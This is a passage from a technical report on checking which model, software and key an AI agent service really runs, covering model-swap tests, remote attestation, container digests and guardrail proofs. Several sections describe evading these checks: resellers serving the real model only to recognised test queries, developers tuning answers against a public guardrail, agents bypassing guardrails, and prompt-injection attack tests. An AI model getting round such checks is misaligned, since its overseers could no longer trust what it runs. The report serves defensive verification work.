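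Cai and colleagues are much less optimistic about logprobs, and conclude that ordinary variation in production systems defeats methods based on them. The variation comes partly from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, in standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A large model does a great many such additions, and their order can depend on the hardware and on how many customers' requests the server is processing together. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that APIs can give different answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most probable token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors,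 and the number of requests in a batch, can change answers significantly. Reasoning models are affected most, because a tiny difference in an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

Both findings can be right, because the two papers compare different things. Monitoring compares a service with its own past, and averaging over many requests removes much of the random variation. Verifying a model's identity means comparing the service with a trusted copy that probably runs on different hardware and software, and averaging does not remove a constant difference between the two systems. Monitoring cannot detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day, because there is no change to observe. It may also raise a false alarm when an honest provider switches to new processors.

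Providers could reduce this noise. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has an experimental setting that makes output independent of how many requests share a batch, according to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*. But the provider has to switch the setting on, and a checker recomputing answers exactly would also need to know the provider's hardware and software. Many APIs don't return logprobs. Zhu and colleagues note that most users can't obtain them, which is one reason they designed their test to work from text.

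### Providers that recognise a test

All these methods fail if the provider sends test questions to the genuine model. Doing so costs the provider almost nothing because tests are a tiny share of its traffic.

A provider need not find it difficult to recognise test queries, or understand the statistics behind the tests. LLMmap's prompts and benchmark questions are public, so a provider could keep a list of them. The two-sample test repeats the same prompt about ten times, which few ordinary customers do. A request for a single token of output also stands out, and answering it takes so little compute that a provider could use the real model for all such requests.

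Sellers already have a commercial reason to pass such tests. Zhang and colleagues found resellers displaying "model verification passed" badges on their price pages, and websites that offer to test whether an API serves the advertised model. A badge may be honest, but a seller who knows which accounts belong to the testing sites could give those accounts the real model and everyone else a cheaper one.

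The best defence is to make tests look like normal use. The rank-based test helps because it needs only one request per prompt and works with natural questions. A checker can also spread the requests over several accounts and over time. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a few probes every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change its supplier at any moment and a pass covers only the period of the test. Disguising the tests doesn't help if the provider chooses which model to run based on something other than the question. It might use the cheap model only at busy hours, or only for customers who have never complained. A provider that had trained a close enough imitation of W would not need to recognise tests, because the imitation's ordinary answers would pass.

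### Testing an agent instead of an API

The supplier in the running example has a harder task than any of these researchers, because it can reach the model only through the shop's refund agent. It can't control the sampling settings or see token probabilities. If it sends one of LLMmap's prompts, the agent may well reply that it only handles refunds. The shop's system prompt may also require short, formal answers, which would remove much of the style that a classifier relies on. Training the classifier on answers given under many different system prompts would help, but a message such as "We can offer €500, payable within 14 days" still contains very little evidence of which model wrote it.

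A two-sample test needs a trusted reference, which here would be the same agent, with the same instructions, tools, memory and customer records, running on W. The supplier has none of these, so it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or from something else. For example, Anthropic's new line in Claude Code's system prompt would probably have made a two-sample test report a difference, even though the weights were unchanged. An agent may also openly use several models, such as a small one to sort incoming messages and a larger one to decide on refunds. Its answers would then come from a mixture of models even if every claim about it were true.

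Tools can also hide a model swap. If the agent looks up a refund amount in the shop's policy database and copies it into a fixed template, two different models will produce the same message.

Behavioural tests are therefore more useful to the shop than to the supplier. If the shop rents W from a reseller, it can send prompts straight to the reseller's API, bypassing the agent's instructions and tools, and run every test the API permits. This protects an honest operator from deception, but the supplier still has to trust the operator's account of the result.

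### Testing without the provider's help

Cai and colleagues conclude that methods based on software alone are fundamentally unreliable, and argue for trusted execution environments, which can report what they have loaded. The team measured only a modest loss of speed from using them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells this kind of computing, got more varied results on Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia processors. The delay between tokens rose by about 1% when the serving software was adapted to the protected mode. It rose by up to about 30% with unadapted software under heavy computation, and by more than 100% when the machine handled few requests at once. The slowdown seems to depend mostly on the software and the load.

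Some other checks need the provider's agreement, which the resellers in the CISPA audit are unlikely to give, since individuals without transparent identity information run 15 of the 17 services. A test of behaviour needs only an account and some money. Zhang and colleagues never told the resellers about the audit, and they still found swapped models, which some customers had presumably been paying for. Even a test that a careful cheat could pass makes cheating harder, because the provider must build a filter to detect tests, keep it up to date and serve the real model whenever a request might be a test.

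Behavioural tests can also reveal problems that checking the model's identity would miss. If the researchers' guess about Gemini 2.5 Flash is correct, the resellers were running the right weights with the wrong settings. A customer who had verified only the weights would have gone on using a service that got more than 60% of the medical questions wrong.

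## How does remote attestation tie a key to the software that holds it?

A signature that verifies under K doesn't show which program holds the private key *a*. Remote attestation can narrow this down with a signed report of the software a machine has loaded, which can include a public key. If the refund agent creates K inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the report includes K, the report can show the supplier which software holds *a*.

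### Who produces, checks and uses a report

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) sets out the Internet Engineering Task Force's vocabulary for these systems, known as RATS. The *attester* is the machine that produces evidence about itself, mostly measurements. The *verifier* compares this evidence with the expected measurements, called reference values, and issues a result. The *relying party* uses the result to decide how to treat the attester. In the running example, the shop's server is the attester and the supplier is the relying party. The verifier may be the supplier's own software or an outside service. Either way, somebody, usually the chip's manufacturer, must vouch that the hardware takes and signs measurements correctly.

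RATS describes two routes for the messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier to check.

The AI company Cohere uses both the background check and the passport. Its *Remote Attestation* describes a hosting service in which each customer runs a proxy, a program that handles the customer's requests and checks Cohere's servers before sending them any data. If the server has an AMD processor, the proxy sends it a nonce, receives the raw evidence and checks most of it on the customer's own machine, leaving only the graphics processor's evidence to a service run by Nvidia. This is a background check in which the customer is both verifier and relying party. If the server has an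 Intel processor, it sends its evidence to Intel's Trust Authority service and receives a signed token, which is the passport. The proxy then checks Intel's signature on the token.

The AMD route gives the customer fresher evidence because the server answers the proxy's own nonce. On the Intel route, the server answers a nonce from Intel, and the proxy relies on the token expiring after a few minutes. The customer also has to trust Intel's service to report accurately whether the evidence is valid. Intel offers proof that the service ran unmodified code, which would help against a rogue employee or an intruder at Intel. But that proof comes from Intel's own hardware, so it adds little for a customer who distrusts Intel. A shop with hundreds of suppliers would probably still prefer a passport, since all the suppliers could accept the same token.

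### How a machine records what it loads

A computer starts in stages. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. In an example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel could go on to measure an application. Each measurement goes into a register that software can't overwrite with a value of its choice. It can only extend the register by the rule

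new = H(old || measurement),

where H is a hash function and || joins two pieces of data end to end. enclaive's *Attestation Report* gives this rule for Intel's registers, which start at zero and use SHA-384, a hash function with a 384-bit output.

In a toy version, registers and measurements have only two digits, and H joins them into a four-digit number, squares it and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00 and the bootloader's measurement is 12, so the first step squares 0012 to get 144, which leaves a remainder of 47. The kernel's measurement is 45, so the next step squares 4745. The last two columns compare the original kernel with an altered one whose measurement is 46.

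| Component loaded | Measurement | Register, original kernel | Register, altered kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 00 | 00 |
| Bootloader | 12 | 47 | 47 |
| Kernel | 45 or 46 | 64 | 49 |
| Agent's program | 31 | 65 | 62 |

A supplier expecting 65 would see 62, even though the bootloader and the agent's program are unchanged. Loading the original components in a different order would also change the result.

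The altered kernel can't stop the bootloader from recording it, because the kernel isn't running yet. Once it runs, it could try to restore the register to the expected value. With the toy function this is easy, since extending the register by 37 turns 62 back into 65. With SHA-384, nobody knows a practical way to find a number that would do this. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, describe the calculation as a one-way hash that prevents anyone from removing a measurement. An altered bootloader could record a false measurement of the kernel, but the code in read-only memory would already have recorded the bootloader. The whole record therefore depends on the code that runs first, which no earlier stage measures.

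People can calculate the expected value in advance. For example, AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives a command for calculating the value of one register in Nitro Enclaves, AWS's version of a TEE. The command applies SHA-384 to 48 zero bytes, which represent the empty register, followed by the name of an access role. This applies the extend rule once.

The supplier can't tell from a final value of 62 which component changed. To find out, it would need a list of the individual measurements, which it could check by running them through the rule and comparing the result with the reported value. Intel describes how to combine its registers with IMA, a Linux feature that keeps such a list while the system runs.

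### What TPMs and TEEs measure

The registers first became common in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that can sign their values with its own key. The firmware and operating system send the TPM the measurements, since it doesn't inspect software itself. These measurements can cover the whole machine, from its earliest changeable code upwards. A TPM doesn't shield the machine's memory, so on an ordinary server an administrator could alter the refund agent after it had started, or copy *a* out of memory, without changing the registers.

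The kind of TEE that cloud companies offer protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a real one. The TEE measures what the virtual machine loads and prevents other software on the real machine, including the cloud company's, from accessing the virtual machine's memory, so the supplier doesn't need to trust that software.

In TDX, Intel's version, a module supplied by Intel measures the virtual machine's initial contents. According to Intel, most of the code and data usually load later, and the virtual machine can record them in additional registers. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* says these registers on its Intel servers record the virtual firmware, the kernel and its settings, and finally the software that runs the model.

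AMD's version, SEV-SNP, produces a launch measurement. On the AMD servers that Cohere uses in Microsoft's Azure cloud, this measurement covers only a layer of Azure firmware, which then runs a virtual TPM. The virtual TPM records the kernel and everything after it, and AMD's report contains data that ties the report to the virtual TPM's keys. A customer therefore has to check two linked sets of measurements and trust the Azure firmware as well as AMD's processor.

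AWS relies on its own hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* explains that the hypervisor provides the measurements and AWS's certificates back the signature. The measurements cover the image file, the kernel and the application, and also identify the virtual machine that started the enclave and that machine's role.

| System | What it measures | Whom the checker must trust |
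|---|---|---|
| TPM | The machine's firmware and operating system, sometimes its applications | The TPM's maker, the first boot code, and anyone who can alter the machine's memory |
| Intel TDX | One virtual machine, at launch and as it loads more | Intel |
| AMD SEV-SNP | One virtual machine at launch; on Azure, a virtual TPM records the rest | AMD, and on Azure the firmware that runs the virtual TPM |
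| AWS Nitro Enclaves | One enclave's image, kernel and application | AWS |

With Nitro, AWS both signs the report and owns the machine. That may be good enough for the supplier, whose main worry is the shop, but it gives no protection against AWS. AWS also offers NitroTPM, a TPM for ordinary virtual machines in its cloud. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers that usually cover the first boot code hold constant values there so that AWS can update this code safely, which means the customer has to take the code on trust.

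### Putting K in the report

None of these measurements mentions K. The refund agent has to add it, in five steps:

1. Inside the TEE, the agent's software generates *a*, computes K from it, and keeps *a* in protected memory.
2. The supplier sends a nonce *n*.
3. The software computes SHA-256(K) || *n* and puts the result in the report's data field, which the hardware leaves free for the software to fill.
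4. The hardware adds the measurements, firmware versions and debug setting, and signs everything together.
5. The software sends the signed report and K to the supplier.

In TDX the data field holds 64 bytes, so a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte nonce fill it exactly. Intel expects software to use the field in much this way, and describes its usual content as a key for setting up a secure channel. The module first produces a report protected by an authentication code that depends on a secret key inside the processor. A separate program on the same machine, typically one that Intel calls a quoting enclave, then checks the code and signs the report's contents with a key that has a certificate from Intel. A distant supplier can check this signature without the processor's secret key, which it would need to check the authentication code.

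The supplier then makes six checks. Leaving out any one of them allows a different deception.

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The certificate chain leads back to the chip maker | The shop writes a false report and signs it with a key of its own |
| The firmware is recent enough | An attacker uses a known flaw in old firmware to extract *a* |
| Debugging is off | The machine's owner reads *a* from memory while every measurement matches |
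| The measurements equal the reference values | A genuine TEE runs some other program |
| The nonce is the one the supplier sent | Somebody replays an old report |
| The hash in the data field matches K | The shop shows a genuine report alongside an unrelated key |

It is easy to forget to check the measurements once the signature has passed. Prem, a company that also sells access to models in TEEs, warns that a valid manufacturer's signature shows only that the evidence came from genuine hardware. A TEE will run a dishonest program and measure it accurately. The reference values for the measurements must also come from someone the supplier has reason to trust, and linking those values to the registered container digest D takes further work.

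The debug setting matters because TDX lets the host read and write the protected memory of a virtual machine started in debug mode. The refund agent would load the same files and produce the same measurements with debugging on. By contrast, a Nitro enclave in debug mode reports registers of all zeros, so it fails the measurement check.

How strictly to treat the firmware version is partly a matter of judgement. Cohere's policy sets a minimum version for AMD servers. On Intel servers, outdated firmware produces only a warning, and Cohere advises customers with sensitive workloads to check the relevant security notices. A supplier that rejected all outdated firmware would probably refuse many honest agents whenever Intel published an update.

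A fresh nonce mainly protects against a thief who extracts *a* through a flaw and then shows the supplier a report from before anybody knew about the flaw. With the nonce, the thief needs a new report on K and can't produce one from another machine. A stranger who replays a report containing K gains little even without a nonce, because the stranger can't sign anything with *a*. But the nonce dates only the signature, and Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine may have taken the measurements long before signing them. If the refund agent started in June and an intruder took it over through a bug in August, a report signed in September could still contain the correct measurements from June.

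Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of reporting on a working agent in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. They put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a Nitro enclave together with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's messages for safety. They then simulated three kinds of cheating. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced a mismatched measurement in all 10 attempts. Changing a byte of the report invalidated the signature in all 100, and changing the agent's answer made it disagree with a hash in the report in all 100. These results show that the checks were working, but not how hard the enclave is to break into, since none of the simulated attacks tried to do that.

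Producing a report took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The agent and guardrail ran 25% to 38% slower in the enclave than outside it. The enclave's hourly price was 18.5 times that of a small ordinary server that could have run OpenClaw, mainly because the enclave has to keep its whole system in memory.

### What the software does with the key

The hardware signs whatever the software puts in the data field. It doesn't check that K is a key, that the software generated it, or that *a* has stayed inside. A program could accept a key from the shop, put its hash in the report and pass all six checks, while the shop kept a copy of *a* on a laptop. The supplier can rule this out only if it, or someone it trusts, has read the code behind the measurement and confirmed that the program generates *a* itself and never releases it.

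Other code running in the same TEE could also expose the key. Jin and colleagues wanted to let developers keep their agents secret, so their enclave measures only a public program that contains the guardrail. The developer's agent loads afterwards and isn't measured. They warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands in the enclave could bypass the guardrail, and the same agent could presumably copy a private key. They suggest restricting the unmeasured part to prompts and other material that can't execute.

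A similar problem arises when several agents share a virtual machine. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* notes that ordinary protected virtual machines run all their code at the same privilege level, so one compromised agent can reach the others. Its system, Omega, uses extra privilege levels in AMD's processors to isolate agents from the software that controls them, and puts each agent in its own sandbox. Without such separation, a report on the refund agent's virtual machine would cover every program in it, not just the agent.

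### Tying the connection to the same key

If the supplier checks the report and then opens an ordinary encrypted connection to the shop's website, the encryption may end at a web server outside the TEE. That server could forward the nonce to the genuine agent, return its report, and then pass the conversation to another program. The report would be accurate, but the supplier would be talking to that other program. The supplier would notice when an offer arrived without a valid signature from K. By then the web server could have read everything the supplier had sent, and unsigned replies could have come from any program.

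To prevent this, the agent can use K when the connection opens. Each side generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the other, and both then derive the same secret for encrypting the conversation. The agent signs the two temporary public keys with *a*, and the supplier checks the signature against the K in the report. A web server that substituted a temporary key couldn't produce that signature. Birkholz and colleagues mention combining the two checks by placing the attestation evidence inside the certificate a server presents at the start of a connection.

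Cohere puts an encryption key in the report instead. Each protected virtual machine generates its own key pair, and the proxy checks the evidence before encrypting requests to the public key, so the machines that route the traffic handle only encrypted data. Cohere also shows customers a green shield in a web app when a server's attestation is valid, but warns them not to rely on it for security because nothing ties the shield to the connection that carries their data.

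### Releasing secrets only to approved software

A private key that exists only in protected memory disappears when the virtual machine shuts down, so the shop would have to register a new K after every restart. TDX has an optional feature called sealing that avoids this. The virtual machine gets an encryption key that the hardware derives from chosen measurements and settings, encrypts *a* with it, and stores the result on an ordinary disk. After a restart, only a virtual machine with compatible measurements can get the same encryption key. The encryption key also depends on the individual server, so sealing doesn't help a shop that wants to use one K on twenty servers.

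The shop could store *a* with a key service, such as AWS's, that releases it only to approved software. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* shows a policy that permits decryption only if the image digest in a signed attestation report equals a stated value. AWS then encrypts the reply to the public key in the same report, so other programs that intercept the reply can't read it.

This exchange doesn't use a nonce. AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document* recommends using one with outside services so that an impersonator can't reuse an old report, but notes that AWS's key service ignores it. That seems reasonable, since an impersonator who reused a report would receive an answer that only the report's original owner could decrypt.

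Model developers can use the same method to control where their weights run. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a process in which the protected virtual machine starts without the key to the encrypted model. The virtual machine obtains a nonce and sends evidence about its processors, software and settings to a key service, which compares the evidence with the approved values. If everything matches, the service sends the key over a secure channel, and the virtual machine can decrypt the model. The relying party here is whoever owns the secret, because they would be harmed if it leaked.

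The supplier should be more careful with a key from such a service than with one created in the TEE. Whoever put *a* into the service may have kept a copy. The shop also controls the policy in its own AWS account, and could temporarily change it to give *a* to another program. AWS logs the image digest for these requests, but the supplier normally can't see the shop's logs. A policy can also accept any image signed with a particular certificate, so the shop doesn't have to edit it after each update. The shop could then sign a completely different program and give it the same K.

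### The claim this supports

Attestation supports claim two, that only software with digest D holds K, once the supplier can connect the reported measurements to D. It doesn't yet support claim three, that the software uses weights W. For example, the agent that Jin and colleagues tested called GPT-5.1 through an outside API, so the enclave's measurement didn't cover the model.

Even claim two depends on the company behind the hardware. With TDX, the supplier has to believe that Intel's design keeps other software out of the protected memory, that Intel issues certificates only for genuine processors, and that nobody has stolen the signing keys from a factory or a chip. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* assumes that the hardware works correctly and doesn't defend against physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Because of physical attacks, Birkholz and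 colleagues consider it reasonable for a verifier to trust a machine on its own premises and distrust the same type of machine elsewhere. If the shop keeps the refund agent's server in its back office, the supplier has to trust Intel's chip to withstand physical attacks by the shop.

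## How are a container's contents checked against a registered identity?

The refund agent's registry entry contains D, the digest of its container image. The attestation report from its server contains hashes of firmware, a kernel and other parts of a virtual machine. The supplier can't compare D with these hashes directly because they cover different things. Something inside the protected virtual machine has to check the image, and the report has to give the supplier reason to believe that it did.

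### How an image gets its digest

The Open Container Initiative (OCI) publishes the image format that most container tools use. An OCI image has layers, a configuration and a manifest. Each layer is an archive of the files that one step of the build added, changed or deleted. The configuration is a short text file that gives the command to run, default values for environment variables, and a hash of each layer. The manifest, also a short text file, lists the configuration and the layers by their digests.

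D is the hash of the manifest. OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises monitoring data, describes this hash as the digest people know a container image by. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that a manifest refers to one particular set of pieces, so its hash is enough to retrieve the whole image. Changing any file changes its layer's digest, which changes the manifest and therefore D.

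D can change even when no file has, so a different D doesn't prove that the files differ. The manifest usually lists digests of compressed layers, while the configuration lists digests of the same layers uncompressed. OCI calls the latter DiffIDs and warns readers not to confuse the two kinds of digest. Compressing a layer again with different settings changes D but not the layer's DiffID.

One image name may also cover several images. Docker describes tags that point to an index, which lists a separate image digest for each type of processor. A registry that accepts the digest of an index accepts every image on the list, so the entry should record whether its digest identifies an index or a single image.

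A tag such as "latest" is a label that the publisher can move to another image at any time. Tags that look like exact versions can move too. The maintainers of the official Node.js images once released a broken build under existing tags as specific as 8.10.0-alpine, and working systems failed when they next downloaded what appeared to be the same image. If the shop registered "refund-agent:latest" instead of D, the entry would refer to whatever the shop had uploaded most recently.

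### Checking an image against D

Suppose the shop lets the supplier download the refund agent's image. The supplier then makes three checks:

1. It requests the manifest for digest D, hashes the bytes that arrive, and compares the result with D in the agent registry.
2. It downloads the configuration, hashes it, and compares the result with the digest in the manifest.
3. It does the same for every layer.

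If everything matches, the supplier has exactly the image that the shop registered, even if the files came from a server it doesn't trust.

The toy hash from the measured-boot example can show what happens when somebody changes one line. It squares a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the image has a single layer with digest 12, and the configuration contains only a refund limit of €500, written 0500. Squaring 0500 gives 250,000, which leaves a remainder of 31. The manifest joins 31 and 12 to make 3112, and squaring that leaves a remainder of 64, so D is 64. The last column shows the same calculation after the shop raises the limit to €900.

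| Part of the image | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | 0500 | 0900 |
| Configuration digest | 31 | 50 |
| Layer digest | 12 | 12 |
| Image digest | 64 | 54 |

The supplier expects 64, gets 54 and rejects the image at step 1. If the shop sent the old manifest with the new configuration, step 1 would succeed and step 2 would fail, because the configuration would hash to 50 but the manifest would list 31.

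These checks don't show whether the files came from source code that anyone can read, or whether the shop is running them.

### Same image, different container

Even if the shop starts image D, the container may behave differently than expected from the image. The refund limit in the configuration is only a default, and the shop can override it when starting the container without changing D. The shop can also mount a folder from the server inside the container, a common way to supply a system prompt without rebuilding the image.

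Other changes come later. An administrator can open a command line in the running container and edit the program. The program may download the newest version of a package each time it starts, so two containers from the same image can run different code on different days. Many AI agents also write and run their own scripts. The image fixes the interpreter that runs a script, but the script doesn't exist until the model writes it.

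A registry can cover some of this by storing more than D. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the organisation's certificate authority can write a list of approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt into the agent's identity token, alongside the approved model. When the simulated attacker replaced the system prompt, ATI stopped 27% of the attacks without checking the prompt's hash and all of them with that check. For a replaced tool, the corresponding check raised the share stopped from 81% to 100%. However, the simulation identified the tool by its module and function name and didn't hash its code. It also ran these checks only once, when a request arrived, so it would have missed a change made afterwards.

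### A guest system that enforces the image

Confidential containers run inside a TEE that protects a whole virtual machine. Software outside the virtual machine still sends requests to start containers, but a small program inside, called the Kata agent in the most common design, accepts or rejects them according to a file of rules called a policy.

A talk at FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, recommended a policy that refuses every request by default and permits only what the program needs. The policy can require an exact image digest while allowing harmless variation, such as environment variables whose names begin with SERVICE_. The talk explained that the policy is a separate file because many customers can use the same virtual machine image, but each program needs its own rules.

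The policy protects the supplier only if the shop can't quietly replace it. Contrast, a confidential container system from Edgeless Systems, connects it to the attestation report as follows:

1. A tool writes the policy for the containers that the shop wants to run, and the policy goes into a document called Init-Data.
2. When the virtual machine starts, the host supplies the hash of this document, and the processor puts the hash in a dedicated field of the signed report.
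3. The processor measures the virtual machine's kernel, its initial file system and the kernel's command line.
4. Before the Kata agent starts, a program inside the virtual machine hashes the document and checks that it matches the field.
5. A checker compares the report with the measurements and the Init-Data hashes that it accepts.

If a dishonest shop writes a looser policy, the hash in the report changes. If it supplies the approved hash with a different document, step 4 fails. If it removes step 4 from the virtual machine, the measurement in step 3 changes. The supplier can therefore conclude that only image D could start, if the policy names D. To check this, the supplier needs the expected measurement of the virtual machine and the expected Init-Data hash, so a useful registry entry would list both alongside D.

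The policy may still be too permissive. Confidential Containers, an open-source project, provides a tool that generates policies, but tells users in its documentation to review them before relying on them. If a policy fixes the image but lets the host run arbitrary commands in the container, the shop could easily change the agent after it starts. The project also has policies for releasing secrets and for judging hardware evidence, but it enforces those in a separate service called Trustee. If the shop runs Trustee, those policies protect the shop more than the supplier.

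Even a good policy leaves some gaps. Edgeless Systems warns that Contrast checks the integrity of the container's root volume but not of other volumes, including the mounted files in which Kubernetes often delivers settings and credentials. If the refund agent reads its system prompt from such a file, the host could alter the prompt. According to the documentation for an earlier version, 1.6, environment variables may also be missing. This could matter a great deal if the agent treats a missing refund limit as no limit. An older release from Confidential Containers had larger gaps, since it didn't measure environment variables at all and a malicious host might have been able to mount a shared file system. The supplier therefore needs to know which version the shop uses.

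### Disks and changes while running

Hashing the image before it starts doesn't help if the machine's owner can change the disk afterwards. The usual protection for files that shouldn't change is a Merkle tree. The system hashes each block of the disk, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. If the root is on the kernel's command line, the launch measurement covers it. A disk with about a million blocks needs 20 levels of pairs, so the virtual machine can check each block it reads with 21 hash computations instead of hashing the whole disk again.

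An agent's memory has to change, so a fixed root won't work for it. Encryption with an integrity check prevents the machine's owner from editing the memory, but the owner could still restore last week's copy. Every entry would decrypt correctly, and the refund agent would have no record of the refunds it had paid since then. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, keeps this memory in a log and adds a number from a protected counter to each entry. The counter only goes up, so an old copy of the log doesn't match its current value.

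Another approach records changes instead of preventing them. The FOSDEM talk discussed logging every request to the Kata agent, so that a checker could replay the log and compare the result with a register. However, it said that not all TEEs have registers that software can extend at runtime. Some requests also contain values that depend on the environment, so nobody can calculate the expected result in advance, and the checker would have to judge each request individually. A policy is easier to check because its rules are known before the container starts, but it can't describe code that the agent hasn't written yet.

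### Putting the image digest in the report

*Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the image's digest directly in the report. It also gives each container its own TEE, which runs only the sensitive program, whereas the usual design places containers inside a protected virtual machine. Docker and the other management software stay outside the TEE, so a flaw in them doesn't expose the program's memory.

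On Intel TDX, the software in the TEE fills the report's data field with

SHA-256(K || *n* || I),

where *n* is the checker's nonce and I is the hash of the container image. In the running example I would be D. The supplier takes K and D from the registry entry, adds its own nonce, computes the same hash and compares. One comparison then covers the key, the image and the freshness of the report. The supplier also checks Intel's signature and the measurement of the virtual machine.

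As with K, the hardware signs this value without checking it, so the value proves something only if the measured software computes I from the files it actually loads. If that software instead accepts I as a label from the host, the shop could start another image and supply D. The link is weaker in the AMD version because Lu and colleagues make the image hash an optional attachment.

Their version for SGX, an older Intel technology that protects single programs, uses two protected programs. The first runs the sensitive work, and the second handles outside communication. The second can produce its own report containing both public keys and both image hashes, which helps a checker that can't reach the first directly. The formula for this report contains no nonce, so an old copy would still match. A cautious supplier would also ask for the first program's report, which does contain the nonce.

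Lu and colleagues compared Arca's speed with that of the Confidential Containers software. On Intel TDX, Arca was faster in most tests, especially when the processor switched frequently between tasks, and slightly slower when programs passed data to each other. On AMD the two were nearly equal, but that test used an EPYC 7401, which predates SEV-SNP, so the result is weak evidence about current AMD servers. Compared with ordinary SGX programs, Arca did better with many threads but much worse at reading and writing files, because each file operation had to cross several extra layers. None of the benchmarks measured how long it takes to produce or check a report.

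The argument for Arca is that having less code to trust means fewer flaws and an easier review. This is most convincing for SGX, because on TDX and AMD each container still has a protected virtual machine with its own firmware and kernel, which the supplier has to trust. A company with many agents would also need many virtual machines. According to *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, a protected virtual machine takes about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can run only about 500 of them.

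### Reporting only what is new

Omega puts many agents in one protected virtual machine and measures them in stages to avoid repeating the slow parts. When the machine starts, the processor measures a small monitor program. The monitor measures the firmware, the firmware measures the kernel, and startup continues only if the results match reference values stored in the monitor. Omega also checks the graphics processor that will run the model.

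A new user then sends a nonce and receives a signed report that covers the nonce, a hash of the graphics processor's own report, and a hash of a temporary public key. The user checks these values and uses the temporary key to set up an encrypted connection. Each user does this once.

When somebody first calls an agent, Omega fetches and measures its code, the model, any LoRAs and the agent's policy, and keeps the results in protected memory. After each request, it measures only the user's input, the user's policy and the answer. It combines these new hashes with the stored ones and the user's latest nonce in a second report. The paper calls this differential attestation and gives these times:

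| What Omega attests | Time | When it has to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds | Before a user's first request |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | At first use |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | At first use |
| Input and answer | About 0.2 seconds | For every request |

Attestation therefore adds about 25.7 seconds to the first answer, and about 0.2 seconds to later ones if the stored results are still available. For a refund agent that handles hundreds of offers a day, the long first check would hardly matter.

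Each step of an agent's work took 5% to 20% less time than with a separate protected virtual machine for every agent, but 7% longer on average than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with ordinary containers. These figures exclude the time spent calculating measurements.

The prototype also lacked the design's hardware privilege levels and measured startup. The researchers estimated that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time, based on how often an agent would switch between them. They used the proof tool Tamarin to show that a valid report implies that a genuine Omega system computed the answer. The proof covers the protocol but not the prototype's implementation of it. It assumes that the hardware reports work and that the connection to the store of agents and models is secure.

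Omega's threat model excludes components compromised after Omega has measured them. A policy on what agents may do partly makes up for this. Software outside the agent's control checks every message the agent sends to a tool or another agent, and can limit the destination, the contents and the number of calls. For example, a rule permitting one payment per refund would apply even to code the agent had just written. In tests of five kinds of attack that used malicious text to mislead an agent, each kind succeeded at least 90% of the time without a policy and none succeeded with one, although one result depended on the user refusing a request for confirmation. Checking a call took about 40 milliseconds.

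The policies didn't restore the models' normal accuracy. One of the models made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts without an attack, 71.2% with malicious text, and 81% with malicious text and a policy. A supplier could be fairly confident that such an agent had stayed within its limits, but not that it had completed its task correctly.

### Attesting a program that runs a private agent

A shop may not want anyone to download its agent, since the agent's instructions and code may be the shop's main advantage over competitors. In the Proof-of-Guardrail system that Jin and colleagues tested on OpenClaw, the enclave measures only the public guardrail program, called the wrapper, and not the private agent the wrapper loads. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server inside the wrapper, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and answers.

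For a message *x* and an answer *r*, the wrapper has the enclave sign a report containing the wrapper's measurement and Hash(*x*, *r*). The user computes the expected measurement from the public code, hashes the message and answer, and compares both values with those in the report. A match shows that the answer came through that wrapper, without revealing anything about the agent's instructions.

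The demonstration on the messaging service Telegram left out *x* and signed only the answer. The signature still shows that the answer passed through the guardrail, but not which question it answered. If the refund agent worked this way, a signed "Yes, we agree" could be attached to the wrong offer.

The enclave's server cost about $138 for 30 days. Jin and colleagues think some developers would pay this to win customers in markets where people don't trust one another. The guardrail itself can cause most of the delay. Checking an answer for factual errors took 16 seconds on an ordinary server and 20.4 seconds in the enclave, far longer than producing the report.

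Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise this as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and Llama Guard 3, which they used for harmful content, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also download the public guardrail and test answers against it until a misleading one gets through. In their example, a financial news agent presents a valid proof along with false advice. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested and considers good practice.

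A further limit is that the wrapper called Llama Guard through an outside API, as it did the agent's own model. The measurement therefore covered the instruction to call Llama Guard, but not the weights that produced its output. The researchers leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

### Registering updates

If the shop fixes a security flaw in the refund agent and releases a new image, that image will have a different digest, and a supplier that accepts only D will reject it. The registry therefore needs a rule for which later images count as the same agent.

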